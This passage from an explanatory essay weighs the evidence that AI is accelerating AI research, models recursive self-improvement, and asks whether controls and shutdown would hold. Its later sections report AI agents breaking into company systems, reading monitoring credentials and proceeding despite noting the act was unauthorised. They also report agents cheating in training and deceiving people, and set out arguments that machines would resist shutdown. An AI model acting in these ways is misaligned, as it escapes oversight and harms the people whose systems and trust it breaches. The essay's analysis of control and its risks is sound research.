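The newest models raise the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. One lucky discovery could cause such a jump, but a lasting change in the rate suggests that the research process itself has changed. The unreleased models suggest a lasting change, though there are few of them and nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

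The drop to 1.4 is a reason for caution about applying the result to AI in general. One possible explanation is that the baseline was too low. METR itself notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, a ratio of 1.9. If a normal pace for the earlier period was 13.5 points, the ratio would be only 1.4.

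The index also favours tasks whose answers software can check. Companies can train models more easily on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness. But scores could also understate progress. METR says that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates have recently risen again.

Readers cannot settle these questions themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and used it heavily. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version still contains the benchmark argument, but outsiders cannot check most of the other evidence that persuaded METR, and thezvi particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the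 public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same data might therefore have reached a different number.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but writes that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", but it had not yet done so when the press covered METR's findings on 6 November.

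Anthropic's earlier public estimates were lower. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the company put the acceleration well short of a doubling. In its August risk report, it still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also reviewed the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted by KSL.

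A doubling of the rate of progress has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when overall progress is running, or looks set to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

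Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of 2. An estimate of 1.9 cannot settle whether it has, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

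### Writing code

AI has taken over coding more completely than any other job in AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder, and one employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

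The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of speed, because the same staff could be producing the same amount with less typing. But Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, though Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.) He starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which treats research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

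research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa finds that the answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers with a fast coding assistant spend less time on code and more on thinking. In one such case, researchers who produce eight times as much code must be coding 23 times as fast, and coding has fallen to 17% of their time. The freed hours raise their output to 2.75 times the old level. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it, so producing eight times as much code requires a speed-up of only about five, and output is 2.9 times the old level.

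The calculation is more sensitive to what the code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, the ten developers whose work allowed a comparison wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which is Kwa's central guess, the real increase is about 4.4 times. He estimates a research gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times after also allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Some code also has little value. For example, METR's staff have used AI to build things like a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times.

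Even this figure measures only the gain per researcher, and research also needs chips. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that a company's overall speed-up equals its researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55, with computing accounting for the rest. If researchers are 2.8 times as productive, the company moves about 1.8 times as fast. For the company to double its pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

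The same rule allows a rough check on METR's estimate. If AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was, its researchers should be about 2.7 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's 2.5. The agreement is only mild support because both figures involve guesswork, and Kwa used data from the spring while METR looked at October.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of them, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers who are 12 times as productive would make the company nearly four times as fast, double what METR measured. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as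 very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into answering an informal Slack poll, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

An experiment gives reason to distrust such answers. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

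Those tools are now old, so the 19% is not a sound measure of AI in late 2026. The gap between belief and result is still relevant because it concerns how well people can judge what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI, which may narrow the gap.

In August 2025, METR started trying to repeat the experiment with later tools. Among 47 newly recruited developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, but the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that may gain most, because developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. This reluctance makes randomized trials, the best way to measure productivity, harder to run as the tools improve.

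Estimates of how much AI helps depend partly on whether people are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about each separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may do nothing for the project.

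Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### Running experiments

Experiments are harder to hand over to AI than coding because someone has to interpret the results. AI has first taken over the parts with a clear score. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised Anthropic's June figures, reports that Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a test of optimising a piece of research work. A skilled researcher reaches about fourfold in four to eight hours. In April 2026 Claude also carried out an open-ended AI safety project, proposing hypotheses, running the experiments and deciding on the next step without instructions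 at each stage.

The second example is more relevant to the sceptics' argument, because the work included ideas as well as execution. But it is a single project that the company chose to publicise.

OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. These interventions make the time savings hard to estimate, because a researcher who makes a one-line correction in a minute may have spent an hour reading before noticing that it was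 necessary.

Kirgis and colleagues provide the best counter-evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The work was unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors then judged the results of the two case studies and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

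Two cases are a very small sample, and the authors were judging a rival answer to their own question, though they were also the people most likely to notice a subtle mistake. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the rejections are weaker evidence about late 2026 than about July. They show that an agent can do all of an experiment's engineering and still fail to produce research that experts accept. The agent would still get credit for much of that work on an index of checkable tasks.

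### Choosing directions and producing a successor

Anthropic has published one figure for work in which AI seems to do more than assist. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude takes the lead under human supervision, a level of automation that Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings.

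This is compatible with METR's conclusion that AI does not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A person supervises even the projects that Claude leads, and many of those may be useful but minor, so a quarter of the work may produce less than a quarter of the progress.

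Leading a project is also different from deciding whether it is worth doing. OpenAI says of its research intern that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic likewise said in its April system card that the acceleration was in engineering, not in research judgement. This may be changing, since METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Nobody cited here claims that AI can yet do the fourth job, producing a successor unaided. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June, "We are not there yet". OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. If the term also covers development in which people take part, recursive self-improvement has probably begun at Anthropic,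 because its models help to build better models, which then help more.

### Which sceptical claims survive

AI can now contribute to its own improvement. At Anthropic, models good at ordinary programming appear to speed up AI research, which Walsh's speech recognisers of 2016 could not do. Even if AI caused only half of the acceleration and the true rate were 1.3, its contribution would be small but real. The frozen-weights objection does not rule out this kind of contribution.

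Erden's claim that there is "no mechanistic path" to recursive improvement has also become much harder to defend. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has sped up without the lifelong learning that Erden considers necessary. A little doubt remains because Anthropic redacted the specifics of what is driving its progress.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. Sceptics usually describe the precondition as software that improves itself without human researchers, and no company has shown that. Yampolskiy's strict standard also remains unmet. Riemer and Peter's point that people start and steer the process still describes these laboratories well, but it is a weaker objection than it was because the pace can double while people remain in charge.

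Walsh's distinction between doing a task and getting better at learning also partly holds. AI has taken on coding and well-specified experiments much faster than it has taken on deciding what to try. If that judgement proves hard to automate, people will increasingly limit the pace of research as everything else gets faster.

One year at roughly double speed doesn't contradict Kaplan's prediction that improvement levels off, because a plateau could still follow soon afterwards. METR looked for signs of a plateau and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got new information, and it is not confident in that finding.

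## Would automated research speed up without limit?

Even if AI took over all six kinds of work that go into a new model, including choosing what to try next, the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow might not happen. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, and the difficulty can grow faster than the researchers' ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore distinguish automated research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more people or chips. Runaway progress requires this acceleration, which self-programming software does not guarantee.

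### A simple model

A single number, the returns to research or r, captures much of the problem. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency or output when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is the level of the software and E is all the research effort so far, then

S = E^r

Doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good if r = 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r = 0.5.

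Now let AI do all the research, so that software twice as good does twice as much research each month. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the software doing the work is also twice as productive, which halves the time:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

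| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The model assumes that AI does all the research, that it never runs short of computing power, that software can improve without limit and that r stays constant.

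With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, which no real system could achieve. In the model, the twenty-first doubling takes less than nine hours, while a training run can take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, concludes that growth can head for infinity only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which would still be dramatic.

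Progress could still come in a burst if r is below 1. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that automation immediately makes research ten times faster. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the next three take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6. Software becomes sixteen times as good in 18 months, and progress falls below its old pace only after that. During those 18 months, people could not easily tell the burst from the start of a real explosion.

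### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Advocates usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person, and even exponential growth can take a long time to produce one. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years.

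Most advocates therefore assume something faster. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

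He is probably right that ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't settle whether r is below 1. One of his own examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about eighteen times the effort, or just over four doublings, to keep up the pace. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, which means r was about 5.

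Chip research did not accelerate, because more transistors did not automatically mean more chip researchers. If they had, an r of 5 would have been more than enough for acceleration, despite the steep fall in productivity. The same feedback looks much less likely to accelerate drug research. The sceptics have to show that ideas in AI get harder to find *quickly enough*, and Thorstad's examples vary too much to show that.

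The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas study AI itself and find, according to the blog Noahpinion, that AI has progressed faster but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The rising cost is weaker evidence than it seems, because progress would cost more each year even with an r of 5, as it did for chips.

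Other sceptics show that a small change in assumptions can turn explosive growth into slow growth. In Bostrom's formula, a system's rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and the resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets the resistance grow in proportion to intelligence as well, so the system gains the same amount each year. The bottom row of the table follows this pattern, because something that grows by equal amounts takes twice as long over each doubling.

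A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers the case where the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than a straight line. The post says it is plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but that nobody knows.

### What r might be

Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical argument on the other side. He argued that if people can build a human-level machine using a method they can extend, they will soon build one somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and Good's argument then applies. The argument holds only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

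Chalmers's premise seems to describe the designer fairly, but it leaves out the difficulty of the remaining problems. A machine may be twice as good at design and face a problem that has become three times as hard. The premise leads to acceleration only if difficulty grows more slowly than ability, and checking that requires measuring r.

In a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a central estimate of 1.2. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.7 months, and the first ten take a little over six years in total. If r is 0.4, the second doubling takes almost three years.

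Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in a single year possible. An r of 1.2 alone therefore falls far short of that, and the research would also have to start much faster than it goes today. Davidson says perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers make the biggest advances, while a company with automated researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. If this cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings at r = 1.2, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take just over six months.

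Dividing the growth rate of AI software by the growth rate of research effort gives a rough estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Research staff and the chips used for experiments have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

The result is exact only because of the numbers they chose. The estimates of software progress they collected range from 1.5 times a year, for the initial training of small models, to ten times a year, for all stages of development together. If effort triples each year, these estimates correspond to r values of about 0.4 and 2.1, so the existing data are compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion.

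### More researchers, the same chips

A company could copy an AI researcher a million times, but it could not copy its chips, and most ideas in AI research have to be tested in experiments that use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models and the other 90% on experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a companion post to Forethought's work, treats a shortage of computing as the best objection to its own case.

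Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a company's speed grows as its researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. If the company's computing power is fixed, software twice as good makes research about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55), rather than twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is above 1.8. With r = 1.2, a 12-month doubling is followed by one of 14.6 months. Even with r = 2, the second doubling takes 11.6 months, so progress accelerates very gently.

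The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing, they can run twice as many trials on the chips they already have. If this held for every experiment, each doubling of software efficiency would have the same effect as doubling the hardware, and the condition would again be r above 1.

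Experiments on small models probably can't answer every question, because researchers want to know what works in the largest models, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that most algorithmic progress so far has depended on scale, with the gains appearing mainly in large training runs. They give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals the computing used to train it multiplied by either that computing or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If computing stays at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles the model's capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing from new data centres.

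A cleverer researcher could also speed up research by wasting fewer experiments, but only up to a limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compares an agent that always tests the best available idea with one that spots it one time in ten and otherwise guesses. However many bad ideas there are, the perfect agent is at most ten times as fast, because both agents take equally long to run each test. Luuk accepts that this matters less in purely digital fields, where tests can be quick. AI research falls between the fast and slow fields, since timing a new kernel takes minutes but judging a new way of training a large model may take weeks.

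Nobody has measured how well researchers can replace experiments. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to infer it from how companies respond to the relative prices of staff and chips, but got no clear answer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are the best way to make progress on a question over which experts "disagree wildly". A company could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others, and see which got further. That would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much extra researchers or computing would help as a cheap substitute.

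### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to master its own development as suddenly as it mastered mathematics. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Three years later, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI overtakes the best human experts within a few years in any field where software can check the answers and let a model practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, and that it suits systems that are persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring areas.

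He also estimates that each copy of an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because today's AI already works about ten times as fast and would also work nights and weekends. Automated engineers could also build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments as people have built so far.

Patel is right that AI research is far easier to check than politics or most of medicine. But it can be harder to check than a formal mathematical proof. A computer can verify a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method may require a training run. By Greenblatt's rule, if researchers do 50 times as much work, their company becomes a little under nine times as fast. That would still be a very large change, but it is a one-off gain from faster workers, and whether progress then keeps accelerating still depends on r.

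In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that enormous numbers of AI researchers would help as much as the models assume. In Davidson and Daniel Eth's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they write. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. Naam reports that real teams of agents do much worse. In the clearest experiments with larger teams, each doubling of the team improves its ability on hard problems by at most the same amount as the previous doubling, and often by less.

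He admits that there are few such experiments. He also accepts that many agents working on separate problems can solve them faster, and much AI research consists of such problems. Even so, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts trouble, because more agents and more computing bring more friction and repeated work.

### How strong is the loop today?

People still do part of the research, so r alone can't show whether progress sustains itself today. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also works for partial automation. They multiply three numbers:

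returns to research × gain in research from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1. In the simple model, software twice as good does exactly twice as much research, so the last two numbers multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r above 1.

They use their estimate of 1 for the returns to research. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive with each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if moving to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

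There is almost no direct evidence of what a point is worth. For a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues use February 2025 as a baseline, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8 and AI gave engineers no clearly measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points works out to 9% a point. That is below 15%, even though the staff's figure is very likely too high. With these numbers the product is about 0.56, so the loop would have to be a little under twice as strong.

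Naam calculated in September 2026 that the software loop's measured strength is 0.1 to 0.2 of what it needs to sustain itself, so it would have to be five to ten times as strong. His evidence comes largely from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Use of AI therefore doubled about seven times, while the number of experiments rose by about two-thirds of a doubling. If output rose in proportion to input at every other step in the loop, this step alone would leave the loop ten times too weak.

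That comparison may be too harsh. If chips limited the number of experiments, AI could have improved each experiment without increasing their number. Some of the tokens surely went to work of little value, and companies may learn to use them better. Naam calls his calibration tentative.

Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from how one measures AI's help. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain in the *value* of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, not four times. With that gain spread over the same 16 points, Cunningham's method gives a product between 0.14 and 0.28, so the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times as strong, which is close to Naam's answer.

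Both are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, and the latest point may help research more than the average one. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's staff polls, the reported gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold. If those answers are accurate, the rise would meet the 15% condition provided the newer model scored less than about seven points above the older one.

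The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics of the METR study attribute Anthropic's progress mainly to spending on compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but self-sustaining progress would have to continue with no growth in compute at all.

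More spending can also keep progress going when the software loop is too weak to. Better models earn more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips train better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating inside AI companies, but it is slower than a software-only loop because chips and power stations take time to build.

### Why an acceleration might not last

If the product does pass 1, it may later fall back below 1. Suppose that training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing in that stage, training still needs half as much as before. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress surges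 in whatever AI is good at improving and then stalls until AI learns to improve the rest.

A shortage of suitable training data could cause such a stall. AI can write millions of mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. It can't as easily do the same for skills that can only be tested in the real world. Researchers, or automated research itself, might get around this by finding an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. Otherwise, AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at everything else. AI research would then accelerate sharply with little effect on the rest of the economy.

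Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who helped develop the economic model, call its calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the limits they examined, which are shortages of data, shortages of computing and the possibility that AI improves only at narrow tasks. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

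## Would developers leave out the controls, and would controls be enough?

Even if AI research accelerated very quickly, people would stay in charge as long as they could still restrict and stop the systems doing it. They would lose control only if the controls were missing or failed. A control is any measure meant to limit what an AI system can do or to stop it, such as isolation from the internet, monitoring or a shutdown procedure. Sceptics doubt that sane developers would build a dangerous machine without such measures, and several incidents in 2026 can be used to test that view.

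### The case from ordinary engineering

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear runaway AI ignore how engineers work. He restated the case a year later in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In his account, engineers develop AI in small steps, as they do any other technology. They design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. He calls the disaster stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control of the world untested. They also require a machine that can work out how to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request.

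Pinker's evidence is the history of accidents. Rates of accidental death in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accident figures and changed rules and designs. Pinker's response to the scenario of a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is that people should not build one.

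Pinker is blunter in an email reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He writes that people who warn about AI imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then point out that it needs them. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard," he adds. He argues that nobody would build a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, since no complex technology serves one goal at any cost.

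The sceptics can also point to the off switch, which Gary Marcus says still works on present AI systems. He writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people leave these systems running "mainly because of greed". But he accepts that superintelligence may arrive someday, though probably not this decade, and that people could lose control of it unless they get much better at AI safety.

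Companies also have selfish reasons to keep control of their products. A model that attacks strangers brings its developer lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and lost customers. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

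Pinker's accident figures are evidence that societies learn to make technology safer. But those lessons came from many accidents, each small enough that plenty of people survived to study it. The same method will work for AI as long as its accidents stay small. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, a response to Pinker's chapter on existential threats, accepts his record of human progress but objects that powerful new technologies create hazards with no precedent. Unlike a food processor, an AI system might also act to get around its safeguards.

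Pinker's point about misunderstanding conflicts with his own view that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If he is right about that, a machine may understand exactly what people meant and still do something else because its training rewarded that instead. During the July break-in, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead.

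### Controls that exist and fail

*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, another reply to Pinker's book, responds to "Don't build one" by saying that people might create a dangerous system by accident. Safeguards could likewise be missing without anyone deciding to leave them out. Existing ones only have to stop working at the wrong moment, for example because a company switches some off for a test or a clever system finds a gap.

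Layers of protection help a great deal if they are independent. If each of four such safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, all four together miss only one in ten thousand. If a developer switches off three of them for an experiment, the remaining one misses one in ten.

A good safeguard can also fail if it faces enough attempts. If a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts and 1,200 agents try it once each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. If that agent can tell the others how it did it, the barrier no longer protects against any of them.

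Real layers also aren't fully independent. Axios reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems in July were able to read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with enough access to one layer can interfere with the next, so multiplying the layers' failure rates makes the system look safer than it is.

### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

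A shutdown procedure is the control of last resort. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave the standard reason to think that a capable machine might resist it. He argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety.

The argument does not assume that the robot has a survival instinct. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it before it plays any of them. Its expected number of wins is then 90. If it can make itself impossible to unplug in the time it takes to play one game, that number rises to 99. A machine that picks the action with the most expected wins will therefore do this before it plays.

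Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this to roboticists' common reply to nervous visitors, "We can always unplug it!" In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, although people at his lectures have stood up and shouted against it.

Nick Bostrom generalized this point in his instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues only because it helps with something else. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals, including survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so we can predict them without knowing a machine's final goal. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which disables its off switch because "you can't fetch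 the coffee if you're dead".

Pinker complains that AI dystopias project the psychology of dominant male primates onto machines. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on that psychology, but it does require a machine that pursues a goal over time, foresees the shutdown and has some means of preventing it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes the last of these. It argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, and that its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would let the program look further ahead on the board but never lead it to consider the electrical socket. This is correct about chess programs and a fair response to Omohundro's example. But it doesn't apply to an agent that can run commands on a computer, because the options that agent searches include actions on the machines it runs on.

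Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that the thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism. It argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. This argument depends largely on the systems being properly designed, but developers don't write a language model's goals line by line. They reward it for doing well on tasks, and it may learn habits they never intended. OpenAI found that cheating by probing hidden files and system settings became more common during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the July break-in, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

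The evidence from real agents lies between the two positions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. This partly supports the idea that goals lead to troublesome sub-goals, but it is not evidence that today's agents fight for their survival.

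### The off-switch game

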